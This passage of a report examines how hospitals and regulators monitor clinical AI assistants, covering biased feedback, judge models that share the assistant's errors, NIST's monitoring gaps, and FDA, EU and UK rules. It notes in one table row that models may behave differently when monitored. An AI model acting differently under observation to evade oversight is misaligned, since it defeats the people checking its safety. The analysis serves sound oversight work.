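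Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients while their measured accuracy stays good. For instance, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient can't survive and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct.

Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by adding back the events that treatment prevented:

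true share of correct alerts = observed share + (events prevented per patient ÷ share of patients with an alert)

In the example, this gives 20% + (3% ÷ 10%) = 50%. It is hard to know that treatment prevented 30 events, because estimating that number requires assuming that no unrecorded factor affected both who got treatment and who deteriorated, which nobody can test. The method also covers only yes-or-no predictions made once per patient. Withholding the model's output for some patients at random would give a cleaner comparison, but that becomes hard to defend once clinicians rely on the tool.

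For free-text advice, the best remedy is to judge each sampled answer by the authority and facts available when it was given. Staff can still use outcomes to choose which answers to read. If a patient bleeds within a week of a question about their anticoagulant, staff should check the answer but not treat the bleed as proof that it was wrong.

### Omissions that users don't notice

More than 80% of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, and a clinician can report a missing warning only if they know it should have been there. Users who already know the facts do notice omissions. In feedback on 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries, Stanford University (2026) reports omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One draft mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral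 drug was there to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A physician thought these omissions were likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

A physician discharging a patient usually knows the case. Someone who asks the hospital's AI assistant how to reverse an anticoagulant doesn't know the full answer, so they will probably notice fewer omissions than the physician would.

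*Beyond Time Saved*, which discusses AI tools that draft clinical notes, suggests that clinicians write their own short version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. Doing this for one in 20 of the assistant's answers would mean 2,500 a month, which is too many. A pharmacist could instead list the essential points for 50 of the 200 sampled questions before opening the answers. At ten minutes each, that would add about eight hours a month.

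### Feedback from an unrepresentative few

Voluntary feedback covers very little of what a system produces. Besides the assistant that Unell and colleagues studied, examples include an AI scribe described in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and a hospital pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*.

| System | Outputs with feedback | Who or what was over-represented |
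|---|---|---|
| Assistant in health records | 1,196 of 74,729 (1.6%) | Nurses, while residents used it often and rarely rated it |
| AI scribe | 467 of 50,123 (0.9%) | One physician, who sent 151 comments; 415 of 470 sent none |
| Hospital pilot | 47 of 815 (5.8%) | Complaints, among ratings that came with a comment |

One sleep specialist who commented often seems to account for an entire category of complaints about the scribe, 17% of the safety-related feedback. A monitoring team that counted complaints by subject might have concluded that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Feedback can also decline as a tool becomes routine, as Griot et al. report of the assistant in a paper on its wider use, which has the same title as the pilot paper.

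If clinicians rated 1.6% of the hospital assistant's answers regardless of quality, they would rate an answer containing a severe error about once a year. Clinicians are more likely to report an error that alarms them, but only if they recognise it. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared automatic hallucination scores for 1,000 popular medical chatbots with their user reviews and found almost no correlation. The number of reviews mostly reflected how many people used a chatbot, so the share of negative reviews would have been a fairer test.

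Incident reports have a similar bias. Participants in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A slightly wrong dose given to hundreds of patients may never be recorded as an incident because it is less likely to make the news than a chatbot's bizarre remark.

Negative ratings were more common where feedback was required. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, where the vendor required a rating, physicians marked 75 of 208 summaries negative, or 36%. In the hospital pilot, users gave a negative rating to 22 of 815 answers, or 2.7%. The tools and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how many complaints users in the pilot didn't make. The hospital group could ask for a rating on one randomly chosen answer in 100 and report the results separately for doctors and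 pharmacists. It should also ask "Did you find anything wrong or missing?" rather than "Was this helpful?"

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge model can read every answer, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the assistant, even if another company built it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

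Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. This rises to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average the team measured within model families using one method. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, it is 3.3%. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore helps a little, and a more accurate judge may help more. In the team's data, the benefit of mixing families was small with one method and absent with another.

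Adding more judges helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so a panel should do better on clear medical facts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

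Giving the judge the correct answer may not solve the problem, because the judge may not follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with plausible wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. A revised guideline puts a judge in much the same position, because the answer key then contradicts what the judge learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may persist in stronger models, because conflicting text badly disrupted GPT-5.2 in a related test.

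A judge can also rely too much on the information it is given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In some tests they also saw a line wrongly listing the old standard as in force, taken from an incomplete record of replacements.

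| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught when the record was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the judges that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost detections for the first three, but it also brought back false alarms about documents still in force. The hospital's list of guideline versions could cause the same failure if someone forgets to update it.

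After a guideline revision, the group can test for outdated judgements with little work, because it has stored the assistant's old answers to the 48 scenarios whose correct answer changed. The judge should now fail every answer that follows the old advice. If it passes one, it is out of date on that point, and the assistant may be too. To find shared mistakes that nobody has thought to test for, the group has to rely on the experts' monthly review of answers that the judge passed.

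### Gaps and barriers in NIST's report

NIST published Rao and colleagues' report as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the comments into six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Examples of gaps and barriers |
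|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable reference answers; drift is hard to detect |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how users change their behaviour |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Models may behave differently when monitored |
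| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Some problems affect all six, including the lack of trusted standards, poor sharing of information, rapid change, weak incentives and the cost of expert staff. Human factors had the widest range of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Researchers may therefore be neglecting an area that practitioners find difficult.

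The report is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often each problem causes a failure or test any remedies. A hospital can therefore use it as a checklist, but not to decide where to spend money first.

### Use and changes that the hospital can't see

Privacy rules and contracts protect patients, but they also limit monitoring. If a hospital's contract forbids the developer to read clinicians' questions, the developer can't notice when answers about sepsis get worse. Removing names from the questions doesn't fully protect privacy, because Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can still identify a user. The hospital could instead send the developer monthly error counts by subject and a few test questions that reproduce each fault without patient data.

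Staff may also take questions to other AI tools. Workshop participants described employees who have an approved AI tool but use personal accounts for certain queries. The invented assistant declines questions about children and chemotherapy doses, so clinicians might ask a chatbot on their phones instead. The assistant's log would then omit some of the most dangerous questions, and its error rate would still look fine. Banning personal accounts would probably make staff less willing to admit using them. An anonymous survey and a quick approved route for out-of-scope questions seem more useful. Kellogg and colleagues also recommend giving recognition and resources to staff who turn their private uses of a model into official ones that the hospital can monitor.

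Developers don't always announce changes to a model. A large hospital group can negotiate a contract that requires notice, but a small clinic probably has to rely on its own regression tests.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

Monitoring takes time from people with other work. Two experts need 40 hours a month for the random sample alone. These reviews are easy to postpone when a ward is short of staff, because no patient is waiting for them. The group should therefore pay for fixed reviewing hours and report every missed review to the hospital's leadership.

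Incentives can also discourage monitoring. The team that runs the assistant may face awkward questions if it reports an error, but not if it never looks for one. Participants in the NIST workshops noted the lack of incentives to report incidents, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A safety office that doesn't depend on the assistant's success should be responsible for the results.

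Monitoring is much less useful when it raises too many alarms. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used. An outside evaluation at one large centre found that the model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Staff who get that many alerts can easily start to ignore them, and reviewers could do the same if a judge model flags thousands of correct answers.

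*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a way to keep reports from getting lost. The team behind Hyperscribe, an AI tool that helps clinicians write notes, received more than 100 comments over about three months of live use. The team linked each comment to an investigation record and gave each investigation an outcome, such as a fix, a request for more detail or an explanation to the user. One fix enabled the tool to distinguish past from current medication orders. In an unresolved case, one patient's data appeared in another's record. The hospital group could add a named owner and a deadline to every report, and treat an overdue report about a severe error as a reason to switch off the affected function.

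### False assurance

Some critics think that weak monitoring can be worse than none, because a reassuring chart may lead hospital staff to overlook how little they know and stop checking in other ways. The self-fulfilling predictions described above support this worry. Rao and colleagues also report a participant's warning that organisations without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Once managers reward a low reported error rate, staff may also lower the number without improving the answers.

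Even very poor data can reveal real problems. Dai and colleagues had comments on fewer than 1% of visits, mostly from a few physicians, but these included 72 in a group about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. The comments couldn't show how common the errors were, but the hospital didn't need to know that to start fixing them. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* argues more broadly that oversight must continue after a product is approved, and treats monitoring as one part of a wider system of regulation.

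The case for imperfect monitoring is stronger than the case against it, provided that it adds to other safeguards and doesn't replace them. Staff can correct an error they learn about from a complaint, even if complaints are a biased sample of errors. Monitoring becomes dangerous when the hospital uses a month with few reported errors to justify dropping the pharmacist's check or extending the assistant to riskier questions. If reviewers find no severe errors in 200 random answers, the monthly report should add that there could still be as many as 750 severe errors among all 50,000 answers.

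## What regulators require

As of December 2026, none of the main US, EU or UK rules on medical devices, AI or bank models requires a developer to test a general-purpose chatbot's health answers for accuracy, or to keep checking them after release. The strictest duties apply to software sold for diagnosing or treating patients. They fall mainly on the manufacturer, the company that puts the finished product on the market. The manufacturer may be the model's developer or another company that built a product on the model.

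### Medical device, decision support or general chatbot

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and no exemption applies. Most devices above the lowest risk level need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report related deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions.

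Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The invented hospital assistant would meet them only partly:

| Condition | The hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces | Meets it while it accepts only text |
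| It works from medical information, such as facts about the patient and clinical guidelines | Meets it |
| It supports the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Meets it if it offers options |
| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software | Fails it for urgent decisions |

The FDA relaxed the third condition in January 2026. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions with no basis in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the changes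 without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions this large.

The fourth condition matters most for accuracy. The FDA thinks a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Its examples of devices include software that assesses the risk of poisoning from the heart drug digoxin and indicates the antidote. An assistant that tells a doctor how to reverse an anticoagulant in a bleeding patient seems very similar. The hospital's assistant could therefore be exempt when it answers most questions but count as a device when it answers the most dangerous ones. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a hospital group that built such a tool only for its own staff.

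The FDA recommends that the maker of exempt software describe how it validated the product, identify each guideline by date or version, and keep its sources up to date. But the guidance is not binding, and the maker decides whether its product qualifies for the exemption. The FDA does not have to see the validation results before clinicians start using the product.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers gets no such exemption, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The rules mostly do not cover general chatbots because their makers do not claim a medical purpose.

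### How a pre-approved change plan works

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for software that changes every few months. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts, which are the first three steps below:

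1. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol covering the data, any retraining, the tests, the pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. It submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA authorises the two together.
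5. When it wants to make a change, it confirms that the change is on the list and runs the tests exactly as written.
6. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, records what it did and updates the product's instructions where necessary. It does not need to apply again.
7. If the change is not on the list or fails a test, the manufacturer keeps the old version or, in most cases, submits a new application.

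Releasing a significant change that violates the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

Suppose a company sold the invented assistant to other hospitals as an authorised device, with a plan that let the company replace the language model. The plan's protocol might require the new model to answer all 400 scenarios without any new severe error. The update described earlier would fail because it introduced three wrong answers about reversing an anticoagulant, and the company would have to keep the old model.

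A guideline revision fits this scheme poorly because the company cannot describe in advance what the new guideline will recommend. It can only describe a procedure, such as replacing the document, having experts revise the answer key and rerunning the test. The pass mark then depends on a key that the company rewrites after the FDA has approved the plan. If the key stayed fixed, a correct update could fail, as in the earlier example of a large revision.

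A plan also covers only the changes a manufacturer makes, so it does not apply if a guideline changes and the manufacturer does nothing. The manufacturer's other duties, such as investigating complaints, might eventually reveal the problem.

A supplier's model update causes different problems. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users what data they used to train and test a modified device, but a company that rents a model rarely knows what the model was trained on. The supplier also controls when updates happen. If it retires the old model and the replacement fails the tests, the company may have to withdraw its product. If it changes the model without notice, patients are exposed to the new version before anyone has run the protocol. A new model can also change every answer, so "replace the model" may be too broad to count as a specific change.

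Change plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one. A separate study, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, checked authorised plans for four elements that the FDA recommends, including a list of changes and a way to notify users. Only 72% reported all four.

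### Monitoring of devices in use, and the 9% figure

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on the market. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, notes that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but the request created no new duty.

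Adverse event reports are the main routine source of information, but they are poorly suited to detecting accuracy problems. If a doctor notices a wrong dose and corrects it, there may be no injury to report, and a single report cannot show that an error rate has doubled. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of these reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading, and that the reports did not cover some of the largest risks, such as unrepresentative training data.

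*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the public approval documents of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. For 9.0% of the devices, or about 62, the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, meaning one designed before its data was collected. Dolin and colleagues cited this figure as the share of FDA-registered AI tools that had a surveillance plan, which is a broader category than the review measured.

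A manufacturer could monitor its device without such a study, or describe its plans to the FDA in documents that never became public. The public documents leave out a great deal. The same review in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* reported that 77.9% of them gave no demographic data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers almost the same devices, found that most summaries did not report the study design. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't see how manufacturers monitor these devices, but weak evidence of how many do. It also can't be applied to chatbots, since most of the devices were tools for reading medical images.

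### The European Union

How EU device law treats software also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states. Before software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment can be sold, an independent body must normally assess it and review the clinical evidence. Once it is on sale, the manufacturer must follow a surveillance plan and write safety reports at least every two years for moderate-risk devices and at least every year for higher-risk ones. These duties already apply, whether or not the software contains AI.

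The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. They must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state what that level is. Organisations that use them must monitor them and tell the provider about risks. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

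| High-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Software that assesses who qualifies for public benefits, or that helps a judge research the law | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under other safety laws | Diagnostic software that needs independent assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. A device manufacturer can build this into its existing surveillance. The amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter. However, Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it will probably have little effect before the dates in the table.

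The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers legal research tools for courts but not those for law firms. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that explains benefit rules without assessing anyone's claim either. In the United States, courts penalise lawyers who file invented citations, so the lawyer is responsible for checking them, not the company that sold the tool.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In a 2023 blog post on large language models, it said that a model adapted or marketed for medical purposes is likely to be a medical device, but that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims.

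Stricter surveillance rules for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, gather data on their devices in use and report serious incidents within 15 days at most. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare.

### Guidance for US hospitals and banks

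A hospital that adopts an exempt tool gets no test results from the FDA, so it must rely on the vendor's results or its own. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit, published AI guidance for hospitals on 17 September 2025. The guidance has seven elements, including continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems, according to *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* (Becker's Hospital Review).

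The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends that hospitals validate tools on their own patients and workflows before use and then monitor them for drift, which leaves most of the work to the hospitals. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as voluntary and non-binding, so a hospital would not lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds that it leaves many details to hospitals, and that nobody has settled who should validate models or who should pay when they fail. According to 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*, the two organisations also plan detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate. NIST's report on monitoring imposes no duty either.

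US banks have had guidance on testing and monitoring their models since 2011. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One section covers how to manage a supplier's model that the buyer can't fully examine, a problem the hospital group shares. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the principles still apply when a bank cannot validate the model or get information from its developer, and the bank should also justify and evaluate any adjustments it makes for its own needs.

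However, the new guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not its customer chatbot. Even for covered models, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports. Regulators plan to ask for information on generative AI. Until they issue something more specific, a bank's chatbot is subject only to general law, such as rules on consumer protection and unsafe banking practices.

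### One chatbot under all these rules

A general-purpose chatbot with a notice that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment is probably not a medical device under US, EU or UK law, even if people ask it about symptoms such as chest pain. In the United States, however, the FDA can look beyond the disclaimer to advertising and other evidence of what the developer intends.

The AI Act still requires the chatbot to make clear that users are dealing with a machine. The developer must also document the underlying model and, if it is among the most capable, assess it for large-scale risks. Neither duty involves checking whether the advice on chest pain is right. The position changes if someone offers the same model for a narrower purpose:

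| How the model reaches users | Accuracy test before release | Monitoring afterwards | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot without medical claims | None required for health answers | None required for health answers | Nobody |
| US decision support that meets the four conditions | The FDA recommends describing validation but does not review it | No FDA duty | Nobody, beyond keeping to the four conditions |
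| US product sold to patients for diagnosis | FDA authorisation, unless the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules | Complaints and adverse event reports; more if the FDA orders it | Manufacturer |
| EU medical device | Clinical evidence, usually with independent assessment | Surveillance plan and regular reports; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Manufacturer, and later also the organisation using it |
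| UK medical device | Evidence that it meets the device rules | Surveillance plan and incident reports | Manufacturer |
| Tool in a US hospital | Local validation, voluntary | Voluntary | Hospital |
| Customer service at a US bank | Outside the guidance on model risk | Outside the guidance on model risk | Bank, under general law only |

The products in the first and third rows could give the same wrong answer about chest pain, but the developer would have had to seek authorisation for only one of them because of how it described each product.

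### Whether to close the gap

One argument for closing the regulatory gap between medical products and general chatbots is that the gap rewards vague claims. A company that states a medical purpose and tests its product accordingly takes on years of duties, while a competitor can avoid them with a disclaimer. Members of the public are also less likely than clinicians to notice a missing warning, yet the makers of the general chatbots they use have the fewest duties.

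Many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools, according to comments sent to the FDA and reported by MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their tools, through measures ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. Hospitals would benefit from passing the cost to manufacturers, but their argument has merit because only the developer knows when a model has changed.

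One argument against classing chatbots as medical devices is that FDA authorisation might not improve their accuracy much. Most AI devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found tests of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only 3 of 1,357 devices. Epocrates notes that the study counted only publicly registered evidence, so the true number may be higher. But if devices are rarely tested this way, classing chatbots as devices would not necessarily lead to such tests.

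Requiring a regulator to approve every new model could also leave people using an older, less accurate one for months. This delay would matter most for people who have no doctor to ask. Coleman would limit monitoring to devices whose consistency is in doubt for some objective reason, which would save the FDA's limited resources. But someone must already be measuring accuracy to notice the problem.

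These objections are much stronger against requiring approval before release than against imposing duties afterwards. A developer could publish its results on held-back health questions, announce model changes and report severe errors without waiting for permission. Lawmakers could spare small companies by limiting these duties to chatbots that answer very many health questions. Such duties seem to suit general chatbots better than device law does. They would raise privacy problems, because finding severe errors means reading people's health conversations.

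Setting the answer key would be even harder, because a regulator that required accurate answers would have to decide whose guideline counts as correct. In the US dispute over childhood vaccines, the government's own health agency is one of the parties.
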